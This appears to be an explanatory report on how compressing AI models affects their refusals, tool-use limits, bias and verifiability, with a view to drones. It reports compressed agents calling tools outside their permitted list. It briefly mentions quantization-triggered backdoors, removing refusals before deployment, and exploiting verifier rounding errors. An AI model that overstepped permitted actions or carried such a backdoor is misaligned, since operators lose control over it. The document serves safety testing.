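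The study found a larger risk in the *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, the study's measure of unstable decisions reached 53%, even though the average success rate of harmful prompts changed only modestly. Quantization and a high temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. A drone builder can avoid most of this instability by setting the temperature to zero.

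Engineers can also quantize the *key-value cache*, the model's working record of the text so far, while leaving the weights alone. A tester who records only the bit width of the weights would miss this change. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested its effects in 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its *perplexity*, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. No bit width was safe for every model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a standard 8-bit cache format changed decisions about 150 times as often as a simulated format with evenly spaced values.

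### Does the size of the error matter, or its pattern?

Quantizing a model to 4 bits makes one small change to its weights, out of a vast number of possible changes of the same size. If refusal is fragile, any change that large might shift a given model's refusals in the same direction, and studies would disagree only because they tested different models. Alternatively, the outcome might depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors. Kaya designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

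The first step was to find reliable shifts. Kaya quantized three models of 3 to 4 billion weights and gave the full and 4-bit versions the same prompts. A stress test measured whether a model recovers once a reply has started to go wrong. A second test used 400 new prompts that disguise a harmful request. The table shows how many more or fewer replies complied after 4-bit rounding:

| Change in points | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
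|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Disguised requests | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The full Llama complied with 45.0% of the disguised requests and the 4-bit version with 34.8%. But the 4-bit version also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in a similar style, so it seems to have become more likely to refuse that style of request rather than better at spotting harm.

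Kaya also labeled 800 of the stress-test replies by hand. By those labels, Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 19.4 points (95% interval 6 to 33), compared with 6.2 by the judge model's labels. Kaya thinks the gap probably arose because many replies hit a length limit, and the judge model did not count a reply as harmful if it had only begun to comply.

The second step was to build fake rounding errors. If $W$ is a weight and $E$ is its rounding error, the quantized model computes with $W + E$. Kaya made versions with the opposite error, $W - E$, and versions with the same errors shuffled among neighbouring weights. Here is how that works for the four weights from the rounding example:

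| Original weight | Rounding error | Quantized | Opposite error | One possible shuffle | Half the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | +0.01 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.125 |
| −0.53 | +0.01 | −0.52 | −0.54 | −0.53 | −0.525 |
| 0.07 | +0.06 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The quantized, opposite and shuffled columns all move the weights by the same total amount. Kaya also made versions with random noise of matching size. If size alone decided the outcome, all of these should shift a model the same way. They did not:

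| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, stress test | Llama-3.2-3B, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Opposite error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled and random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The fake errors caused shifts that averaged close to zero, and reversing the real error reversed the direction of the change. Neither reversed result was significant by itself, but each differed clearly from the real error's result. The shifts grew roughly in proportion as Kaya scaled up the error.

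The evidence is weaker for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's three shuffled versions shifted by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, an average of almost half the real effect, so part of Llama's shift may come from something less specific than the exact pattern. Six fake errors per model is also a small sample.

With only half the rounding error, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often, though its predictions of ordinary text had barely changed. An engineer who compared perplexity before and after quantization would probably miss the drop in compliance.

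The format mattered as much as we would expect from this explanation. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not Llama's. Q4_K_M shifted neither model, though another format that also uses 5 bits per weight did shift Qwen2.5-3B. No 8-bit version produced a significant shift, so Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and otherwise comparing each 4-bit version with its original. These errors are accidental, but Kaya notes that an attacker can also prepare a model to behave well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it.

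### Why the studies disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama 3.2 3B, and their results seem to conflict. In Kadadekar's tests, the AWQ version refused harmful requests 22.7 percentage points less often than the original. In Kaya's, the AWQ version complied with disguised requests only 1.0 point more often, which could be chance, and the GPTQ version complied 5.2 points less often.

The tests differ in at least three ways. Kadadekar's refusal test used openly harmful requests, while Kaya's used disguised ones. They used different quantization software, which probably produced different rounding errors even where the method had the same name. They also scored the replies differently. If Kaya is right that the exact errors decide the direction of the change, both results can be correct, and neither predicts what a third AWQ version of the same model would do.

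Some of the disagreement is noise. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four unquantized models on 876 harmful prompts, varying the random seed and the temperature. About 14% of the prompts fell below the study's threshold for a stable decision. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of changed decisions rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at 1. Kaya's 8-bit versions also changed the judge's label on 3 to 10% of the stress-test prompts, while the overall rate stayed about the same. A small study with one reply per prompt could easily mistake such changes for an effect of quantization.

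Most of the models are also small. Kaya's largest has 4 billion weights, and Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models with 13 billion or more. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou included a 72-billion-weight model, but they quantized the cache rather than the weights. This bias towards small models is convenient for drones, because those are the models that fit on them.

### Can a tester spot a bad version cheaply?

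So far, examining a model's internals has not been a reliable way to tell which compressed versions have lost their refusals. In Kadadekar's 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions, the internal direction linked to refusal was almost identical to the original's, with a similarity above 0.97 out of 1, even in the versions that lost most of their refusals. The neurons most associated with safety had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, but this was generally true across the versions, so it did not distinguish the dangerous ones. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding moved Qwen2.5-3B's internal state away from refusal, as expected, but several other versions moved it nearly as far without making the model comply more.

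The wording of refusals was more useful. A chat model typically refuses in a few stock phrases, and Kadadekar noticed that versions which lost refusals also began the remaining ones in more varied ways and made them longer. The *Refusal Template Stability Index* turns this into a score:

$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is the size of the change in one feature, rescaled from 0 to 1. The features are the share of replies with the most common opening, the share of openings that occur only once, the overall variety of openings, and the average length of a refusal. The weight $w_i$ is larger for features that tracked lost refusals more closely.

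With a cut-off of 0.10, the index flagged all nine hidden dangers and a tenth, borderline version, and it cleared 23 of the 45 quantized versions. The best single feature also cleared 23 but caught nine of the ten, and the change in the refusal rate caught eight. Kadadekar chose the features and the cut-off using the same 45 versions, so the index needs recalibrating before anyone uses it on other models or software. The team must still run harmful requests through the compressed model, so the screen mainly saves the work of judging the answers. Kadadekar treats a high score as a reason to run full safety tests, but does not treat a low score as proof of safety.

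### Keeping to permitted actions

Besides refusing some requests, a model that controls equipment has to stay within the set of actions open to it. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* with *agents*, models that act by calling software functions known as tools. Each agent had a list of tools for handling customer support at a phone company or a shop. In the phone tasks, the simulated customer had separate tools for operating the phone. An agent broke the limit when it called a tool that wasn't on its list, nearly always one that belonged to the customer.

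The team quantized the weights to 4 bits with AWQ and ran 456 conversations per version. These are four of the six models they tested on the phone tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed, 16-bit → 4-bit | Calls outside the list, 16-bit → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.7% → 65.4% | 19.5% → 38.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 54.2% → 50.7% | 19.3% → 23.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 98.2% → 96.3% | 0.3% → 1.2% |
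| Qwen 3.6 27B | 96.3% → 96.9% | 0.4% → 0.5% |

Gemma 4 31B's share of calls outside the list doubled, while its task score hardly changed. Qwen 3.5 27B had the only other significant rise, which was much smaller. At 8 bits, no model went outside its list significantly more often.

The score stayed flat because the test software rejected the bad calls and let the agent try again, up to ten failed calls per conversation. An armed drone can't retry after some mistakes. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores as if the limit were two failed calls, the gap between Gemma's full and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

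Quantization made old mistakes more frequent but created almost no new ones. Only 0.18% of the 4-bit Gemma's bad calls named a tool that the full model had never wrongly called. Testers can therefore start with the mistakes the full model occasionally makes and check whether the compressed model makes them more often. It is also mildly reassuring if the full model makes no such mistakes, though only 0.3% of Qwen 3.5 27B's calls at full precision were to tools outside its list, and it still got worse when quantized.

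The agents called tools they did not have, but this broke no explicit prohibition, so the study measures confusion about what is permitted rather than willingness to disobey.

Evidence on whether compressed models still follow written instructions is also mixed. Dutta and colleagues saw a 4-bit Llama 2 70B ignore instructions that the original followed, but von Rad and colleagues found no loss in a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B.

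### Stereotypes in longer answers

In *QuantiBias* (2026), Ferrara looked for damage that short tests would miss. Models had to continue 160 articles that open with a stereotype about some group. A full model often challenges the stereotype, corrects it or declines to go on, and Ferrara counted each of these responses as a rebuttal. The models were much larger than Kaya's, with 27 and 31 billion weights. Ferrara measured the bits per weight from the files because the labels were misleading, with two versions labeled "3-bit" storing 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight.

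| Version | Measured bits per weight | Change in rebuttals, points | Change in endorsements, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, "4-bit" | 5.24 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, "3-bit" | 4.31 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B, "3-bit" | 4.01 | +4.4 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, "2-bit" | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, "1.75-bit" | 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, "2-bit" | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 |
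| Bonsai-27B, trained from Qwen at 1 bit | 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4 |

Compression down to 4 bits changed little. At 2.8 bits and below, every version's rebuttal rate fell by at least 25 points. The two Qwen versions at this level did not endorse the stereotype more often, mainly because they often just repeated the opening they had to continue. Gemma and Bonsai did continue it, and they endorsed the stereotype more often. When a second model judged the responses, most of Bonsai's increase remained, but Gemma's was only 5 points.

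Refusal tests did not reveal the problem. Bonsai still refused 98.8% of plainly harmful requests, but it declined to continue only 2.9% of articles, compared with 26.1% for the full Qwen. Training a model to refuse one kind of request doesn't guarantee that it will decline another, and compression can remove one behavior while leaving the other. Bonsai's score on a multiple-choice bias test fell by 7.7 points, but that test did not measure the lost rebuttals.

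In the August article, Ferrara reported stereotypes in 24 to 27% of open-ended answers across the compression levels tested. Much of the problem therefore comes from the original model, though heavy compression can add to it. Ferrara cites work by Rath and Maliakkal in which 3-bit quantization made 6 to 21% of previously unbiased answers stereotypical. The article also cites work by Hua and colleagues showing that changes in opposite directions often cancel in the total, so multiple-choice tests can hide them.

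### Repairs

One repair is to leave the weights that matter most for safety unquantized. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, give each weight $\theta$ a score:

$$\text{score}(\theta) = I_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \beta\, I_{\text{general}}(\theta)$$

Each $I$ measures how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the model's performance on one set of examples, either safety-related or general. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. The method calculates a similar score for fairness, adds the two scores, keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and quantizes the rest to 4. The paper reports that this reduces the loss of safety and fairness without retraining the model.

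The repair costs memory. Protecting a tenth of an 8-billion-weight model would raise its average from 4.5 bits per weight to

$$0.9 \times 4.5 + 0.1 \times 16 = 5.65$$

and its size from 4.5 GB to 5.65 GB. On a module with 8 GB that might still fit, but protecting half the weights would take 10.25 GB.

Another approach changes what the quantizer tries to preserve. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, use both the finished chat model and the *base* model from which its developers trained it. Their method adjusts how the weights and activations are rescaled and rotated before rounding, so as to minimize

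$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quantized}}) - \alpha\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quantized}})$$

The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model, and the second pushes it away from the base model, which lacks the safety training. The second term uses only the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most. Without that restriction, a high $\alpha$ ruined the model's ability to predict text.

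With 4-bit weights and activations, the method recovered between a tenth and three quarters of the safety score that the best rival method lost:

| Model | Full chat model | Best rival at 4 bits | Wee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

These scores come from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of whether a model can identify what is safe, so they are little evidence of whether it refuses harmful requests. When Kharinaev and colleagues gave SafetyBench to Llama 3.1 8B and to a copy altered to remove its refusals, both scored 73.9%. Wee and colleagues did test Qwen2 7B's resistance to harmful prompts, and they report that their method did best there too.

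Developers can instead patch a model after quantizing it. *Q-resafe* (2025) retrains part of the quantized model on examples of safe behavior. Wee and colleagues object that this needs extra curated data and gives up some of the efficiency that quantization was meant to provide. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le proposes moving the quantized weights back towards a region associated with safe behavior.

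Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou use 20 prompts to diagnose how a model with a quantized cache fails, then choose a suitable precision for each layer. This recovered up to 97% of the lost safety behavior, though less in some models, and used at most 7% more memory. The procedure took about 35 minutes on a graphics chip.

A repair also produces new rounding errors, and Kaya's results give no reason to assume these are harmless. Kadadekar argues that developers should check repairs by testing refusals and other safety behavior directly, rather than looking at quality scores.

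### What carries over to weapons?

Small detectors have no refusals to lose, and a military that puts a language model on a drone may not want refusals, since a planner that won't discuss weapons is of little use. Builders who use open-weight models can remove refusals before compression. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a copy of Llama that had been altered to remove refusals, and it gave safe answers to 63% of their questions, compared with 93% for the original. None of their quantized Llamas dropped nearly as much.

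An armed drone needs different limits. It should break off an attack when ordered to, stay inside its assigned area, leave protected people and buildings alone, and wait for approval where the rules require it. None of the studies described here tested an abort command or an engagement constraint on a compressed model. How far their results apply to these limits depends on how the builder implements them.

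Ordinary software can enforce a limit, for example by ending the attack run when an abort signal arrives. Quantizing the model cannot alter that code, just as it could not stop Jang and colleagues' test software from rejecting calls outside the list. But the code may still rely on the model's output. For example, a rule against attacking ambulances fails if the compressed detector labels an ambulance as a truck.

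If the limit is a written instruction to a language model, compression could make the model ignore it more often. The closest evidence comes from Jang and colleagues' agents, most of which showed no significant change. A builder cannot tell in advance whether a new model will behave like Gemma 4 31B or like Qwen 3.6.

If developers trained the limit into the weights, refusals are a reasonable but limited comparison, because refusing a harmful request means disobeying someone, and breaking off an attack on command means obeying. A compressed model that complies more readily might follow abort orders more reliably but also follow unlawful orders to strike. One that refuses more might disobey either order. A refusal test therefore cannot replace a test in which someone orders the compressed model to stop.

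Such a test should also resemble a mission. Kadadekar sent each harmful request as a single message, whereas an abort order might arrive after a long series of images, instructions and earlier decisions, when the planner is already committed to a target. The test should be in the operators' language, too. Al Hakim and colleagues tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and found that quantization did more damage outside English, so a planner that obeys "abort" in an English test may be less reliable when the order comes in Ukrainian.

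## How can one show that a compressed model is close enough to the original?

A team can prove mathematically that the compressed model's outputs stay close to the original's for every input within some range, or it can run both models on a sample of inputs and count the differences. A proof is stronger because it also covers inputs that nobody thought to test, including ones an enemy might choose. But today's proof methods work only for small networks and simple properties, so most drone builders rely on testing.

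### A 2 GB table compressed to 2.4 MB

Much of the research on proof concerns ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its designers first stored a score for each of these five options in a table covering 120 million situations. The table takes up more than 2 GB, but they wanted something under about 120 MB that would run on older certified aircraft computers.

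Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to imitate the table, much as a student imitates its teacher in distillation. It needed only 2.4 MB and chose a different option from the table in 2% of situations. However, it took 50 times as long to give its advice, so they split the work among 45 small networks and ran one at a time. They then compared the table and the small networks in 10 million simulated encounters:

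| Version | Near-collisions per 10 million encounters | Chance that the advice reverses direction |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 1,846 | 4.8% |
| After removing a sudden jump in the scores | 1,564 | 4.4% |
| After also training on the scores as adjusted in flight | 1,451 | 3.1% |

The first compressed version had 25% more near-collisions than the original table. The final version had 21 fewer than the table, but that difference may be due to chance. Julian and colleagues point out that simulations cannot guarantee correct behavior in every situation.

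### What researchers proved, and what they missed

Each small network has 300 units that output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. If an engineer knew which units would output zero, the network would reduce to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But there are $2^{300}$ possible combinations, far too many to check one by one.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to skip most of these cases. Their algorithm searches for an input that violates a given property, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it cannot make progress otherwise. At its deepest point, the search had split 69 of the 300 units. If the search exhausts every possibility without finding a violating input, the property holds.

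The researchers proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, which took about eight hours. Proving another property for 41 networks took 110 hours, and the search did not finish for the other four. They also found an input for which one network's advice contradicted the original table's. Compression had introduced this error, which simulations had already hinted at, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

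These proofs cover one piece of advice at a time, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them, so a planner can pass every check on single outputs and still collide. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near-collisions to see whether any could begin with the aircraft at a safe distance. They found such cases even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. The original table also allowed near-collisions in simulation, so compression may not be the cause.

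### Why a proof may not hold on the drone

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but real chips round them. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding in their solver leaves its results without a strict guarantee. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit these rounding errors. They dimmed a photo until a verification tool could only just prove that small changes would not alter its label. Then they made tiny random changes within the permitted range until the real program gave a different label. Different arithmetic routines for the same network had different rounding errors, so Jia and Rinard had to search for failures in each routine separately.

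The random changes were about two ten-millionths of the full brightness range, far smaller than the step between adjacent levels in an ordinary camera, which records only 256. An enemy could hardly produce such an image by painting a vehicle. But quantization causes much larger errors, which can invalidate a proof even without an attacker.

Suppose a team has proved that the full model scores "truck" at least 0.15 above "car" for every slightly altered version of an image. If quantization can move each score by up to 0.1, "truck" could fall by 0.1 and "car" could rise by 0.1, which would put "car" first. The proof carries over only if the margin $m$ is more than twice the largest change in any score, $\tau$:

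$$m > 2\tau$$

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this rule to extend a proof from a pruned network to the original, and the same reasoning can extend a proof from the original to the pruned network.

In *QEBVerif*, Zhang, Song and Sun (2022) give the same warning about robustness, which Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner had studied earlier. Quantization doesn't always make a network less robust. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), a small network that reads handwritten digits resisted one kind of attack better at lower bit widths. This is weaker evidence than a proof, because another attack might have worked.

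To use the rule, a team needs to know $\tau$. It could calculate the range of each model's output separately and subtract, but this gives a loose limit. If both models' scores lie between 2 and 5, the calculation allows a difference of up to 3, even if the two scores are always nearly equal. Zhang and colleagues instead track the difference from layer to layer, which gives a much tighter limit because the two models have similar weights. If the limit is still too loose, they turn the question into an optimization problem that a standard solver can solve exactly.

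In a toy example with 4-bit numbers, rounding only the weights changed the output by at most 0.044, and rounding the activations as well raised the maximum to 0.067. The real tests covered ACAS Xu and digit-reading networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, at 4 to 10 bits.

Quantized networks can be harder to verify than full-precision ones, even though each number has only a few possible values. Katz and colleagues showed that checking simple properties of a network in exact arithmetic is NP-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponentially long. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) shows that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Several tools attempt it anyway. *QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) checks the program that runs the network, accounting for the limited number of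 bits in each value. *MUC-G4* (2025) proposes an incremental method for checking compressed networks, so that engineers don't have to start from scratch.

### Proving that most inputs are safe

A strict proof that a compressed network stays close to the original fails if the outputs differ by more than a set limit on even one input, however unlikely that input is. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, give the example of two compressed networks that both fail, although one exceeds the limit on 0.5% of inputs and the other on 10%. They therefore prove that the outputs stay within a chosen tolerance for at least a given share of inputs. Their method also works for pruned networks, which earlier tools could not compare with the originals because the layers no longer matched. They make the layers match by putting zeros where the deleted units were.

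For one digit-reading network, one method could guarantee 99.99% similarity between the original and compressed networks for pixel changes of up to 3.2% of the brightness range, compared with 2.1% for an earlier method. It improves on the earlier method by taking into account how little the difference between the two networks varies. The guarantee covers only random changes to the pixels of a known image, so it doesn't show how often the two networks would agree on the scenes that a drone flies over.

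### How large a network can anyone verify?

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools on the same problems. The best one settled 3,164 of 3,373 in the main part of the competition. ACAS Xu has become a standard exercise, with a limit of about two minutes for checks that used to take up to several days. The other networks included much larger ones:

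| Network | Weights | Property to prove or disprove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is sensible across a range of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| Traffic-sign readers, mostly with 1-bit weights | 0.9–1.8 million | The label stays the same under small pixel changes |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change |

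The size of the largest network is a little misleading, because some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers have just two or three layers and classify about 60% of small photos correctly. There was also a YOLO detector, but its proposers had replaced most of it with a much smaller network and shrunk the images to 52 by 52 pixels. A detector that takes 640-by-640 images processes about 150 times as many pixels.

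A successful proof still needs an independent check, because eight of the 13 tools gave at least one result that was wrong or lacked the required evidence. The winner gave one such result, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none. Two people built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, so better verification tools may arrive faster than they used to. A new file format lets engineers state properties that involve several networks, such as a limit on the difference between a full model and its compressed version.

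The Tartu person detector has only about 22,000 weights, so it might be small enough to verify. But the team would still have to write what it wants to prove as a formula, which is easy for a condition like "no pixel changes by more than 1/255". When the condition is hard to write that way, such as "the vehicle is partly hidden by smoke", a team has to collect images and measure how the model behaves on them.

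### Is the compressed model worse, or was it bad luck?

Suppose a team runs both models on the same 1,000 images. Compression turns 50 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. If compression did no overall harm, each of the 80 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of at least 50 going from right to wrong would be under 2%. The loss is therefore probably real.

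This is a version of *McNemar's test*, a statistical test from 1947. It uses only the flips, because cases where both models are right or both are wrong can't be used to tell which is better. A team that treated the 80% and 78% as results from two unrelated sets of images would calculate a 14% chance of seeing such a drop by luck, and would probably dismiss the drop.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied the test to chat models on more than 20,000 questions. The last column gives the probability of a loss at least this large if compression did no harm:

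| Version | Change in accuracy, points | Flips | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncompressed, run again | +0.02 | 1.3% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit (FP8) | +0.04 | 8.7% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit key-value cache and attention | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.002% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | Practically zero |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit (FP8-dynamic) | −0.20 | 3.2% | 6.3% |
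| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit key-value cache and attention | −0.29 | 4.2% | 2.5% |

Two of the 8-billion-weight versions had almost the same flip rate, but only one had lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues therefore argue that testers should look at the direction of the flips as well as their number. The uncompressed model also has flips of its own, and this noise floor rose to 2.8% when the researchers changed the software or hardware.

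Damage can also be limited to one kind of task. With 8-bit weights, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.11 points overall, well within chance. But when Kübler and colleagues looked for a large drop in any single set of questions, they found one that had a 1.4% probability of being at least that large by chance. Because they tested many versions, one such result could still be luck, but a similar drop in a detector's accuracy on ambulances would be worth checking.

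### "No significant difference" does not mean "equivalent"

A small test can miss a serious loss of accuracy. If the team had used 100 images and found 5 losses and 3 gains, accuracy would still have fallen by 2 points, but chance alone would produce a result at least that bad 36% of the time. The 90% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, would run from a loss of 6.6 points to a gain of 2.6. A developer could correctly report "no significant difference" even if the compressed model were much worse.

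An *equivalence test* assumes that the compressed model differs too much from the original unless the data show otherwise. Before testing, the team agrees on an equivalence margin, the largest difference it will tolerate. The compressed model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. A small test usually produces a wide interval, so the model is more likely to fail than to pass for lack of data.

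The two 70-billion-weight versions in the table show why it is better to test whether the difference from the original falls within a set margin than whether it is statistically significant. At the usual 5% cut-off, one version is significantly worse than the original, with a confidence interval that runs from a loss of 0.06 points to a loss of 0.52. The other isn't, because its interval runs from a gain of 0.01 points to a loss of 0.41. But both intervals lie within an equivalence margin of 1 point, so both versions pass that test.

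The margin should depend on how much harm the extra errors could cause. A loss of two percentage points may be acceptable for a camera that counts cars, but for a detector that looks for civilians near a target, it could mean 20 more missed people in every 1,000. Someone with the authority to accept the risk should choose the margin, as with the operating threshold.

### How many cases are enough?

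The number depends on the flip rate $p$ and the equivalence margin $\Delta$. If gains and losses balance, the measured difference in accuracy over $N$ paired cases typically misses the true one by about $\sqrt{p/N}$, as Kübler and colleagues show. Suppose the team accepts a 5% risk of approving a model that is worse by the full margin, and wants a 90% chance of passing one that is exactly as accurate as the original. It then needs

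$$N = \frac{p\,(1.645 + 1.645)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

One 1.645 comes from the 5% risk. The other comes from the 90% chance of passing, which leaves a 5% chance of failing on each side. With a flip rate of 8% and a margin of 2 points, this gives

$$N = \frac{0.08 \times 10.82}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases:

| Flip rate | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 0.5 points |
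|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 540 | 2,200 | 8,700 |
| 8% | 2,200 | 8,700 | 35,000 |
| 20% | 5,400 | 22,000 | 87,000 |

The team won't know the flip rate in advance, but can estimate it from a few hundred cases. It should also plan for enough cases to allow for a small real loss. With 2,200 cases and a margin of 2 points, a compressed model that is truly 1 point worse passes only about half the time. Giving that model a 90% chance of passing would take about 6,900 cases. If the team doesn't mind the compressed model being better, it can test only for losses, which takes about 1,700 cases instead of 2,200.

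Labeling is usually the expensive part of testing, but a paired test needs little of it. When both models give an image the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so nobody has to check which. With 2,200 images and an 8% flip rate, people would need to label only the 200 to 250 images on which the models disagree, including those where both are wrong.

The same method works for flights, with each simulated mission counted as one case and the team recording whether each model succeeded from the same starting point. For results that aren't simply right or wrong, such as the distance from a target, Kübler and colleagues use a *permutation test*, which randomly swaps the two models' scores to see how large a difference chance would produce.

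### Errors too rare to see

A compressed model might do something catastrophic once in several thousand missions, such as ignoring an order to abort. Suppose the team runs 3,000 trials without seeing this. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean record would be

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

The team can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1 in 2,000. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 630.

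The trials also have to be independent. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames is 100 seconds of video, probably of the same few vehicles in the same light. Three thousand separate scenes would be much better evidence. Few teams can fly that many missions, so simulation is often the only way to study rare failures, as it was for ACAS Xu's near-collisions. A drone team would still need real flights to check that the simulator resembles real conditions.

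### Which cases to choose

Only a random sample of realistic inputs directly estimates how well the model will do in use, but most of the sample will be easy cases where no reasonable compression would change the result. To find a way to leave these out, Kübler and colleagues ran the uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 exam questions, with a little randomness in its choice of words. The model got about 5,600 of the questions either right every time or wrong every time.

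Removing those cases still kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache. A team could do something similar for a detector by adding slight noise to each image and keeping only the images where the result changes. If the removed cases never flip, removing half of all cases would double the flip rate and any difference in accuracy, so a 2-point margin would become 4 points. The remaining 1,100 cases would then be as informative as the original 2,200.

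The shorter test misses the other 11 to 14% of flips, which may be the most worrying because they affect answers that had seemed secure. A team can use the short test to compare many candidates, but should test the final version on the full set.

Rare classes need their own samples. If 1% of the vehicles in a test set of 2,200 are ambulances, the set has 22 ambulances, far too few to show that the compressed model is close enough to the original on that class. Testing ambulances alone, with a margin of 5 points and a flip rate of 8%, takes about 350 ambulances. Snow, smoke, night and distant targets also need their own samples.

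Testing more groups also makes it harder for a model to pass in all of them. If ten independent groups each have a 90% chance of passing when nothing is wrong, all ten will pass only 35% of the time. The team should use larger samples for each group rather than ignore the groups that fail. It should also report hard cases, such as images taken in fog, separately from the random sample, because combining them would give hard cases more weight in the overall accuracy than they have in actual use.

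### Testing on the drone's own computer

The same compressed model can score very differently depending on the software that runs it. Kübler and colleagues found that a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 39 points lower than the original in vLLM, a widely used program. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same file in another program, and they suspect a bug in vLLM. A team that tested the file in the other program and then deployed it in vLLM would have approved a model that performed much worse in use than in testing.

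If the full model doesn't fit on the drone, the team can still run a paired test by running that model on a desktop computer, saving its outputs, and then running the deployed compressed model on the same recorded frames, using the drone's own chip. The test should include the code that resizes images and removes duplicate detection boxes. Recorded frames are enough to test a detector, but a model that steers also needs a closed-loop test in a simulator or in flight.

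Even formal verification needs a reference system for checking results. When a tool in the verification competition found an input that seemed to violate a property, Ladner and colleagues checked it with one version of one program. They warn that borderline cases could give different results on another system.

### Is the approved model the one that is running?

After approval, a software update or a supplier might change the model without telling anyone. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical way to check for such changes in language models that outsiders can use but not inspect. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the running model and from a trusted reference copy, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same model. A common method is to measure the difference between the two sets, then mix all the answers together, split them at random many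 times, and count how often the difference is at least as large. The paper comes with a million answers from five models, including quantized versions.

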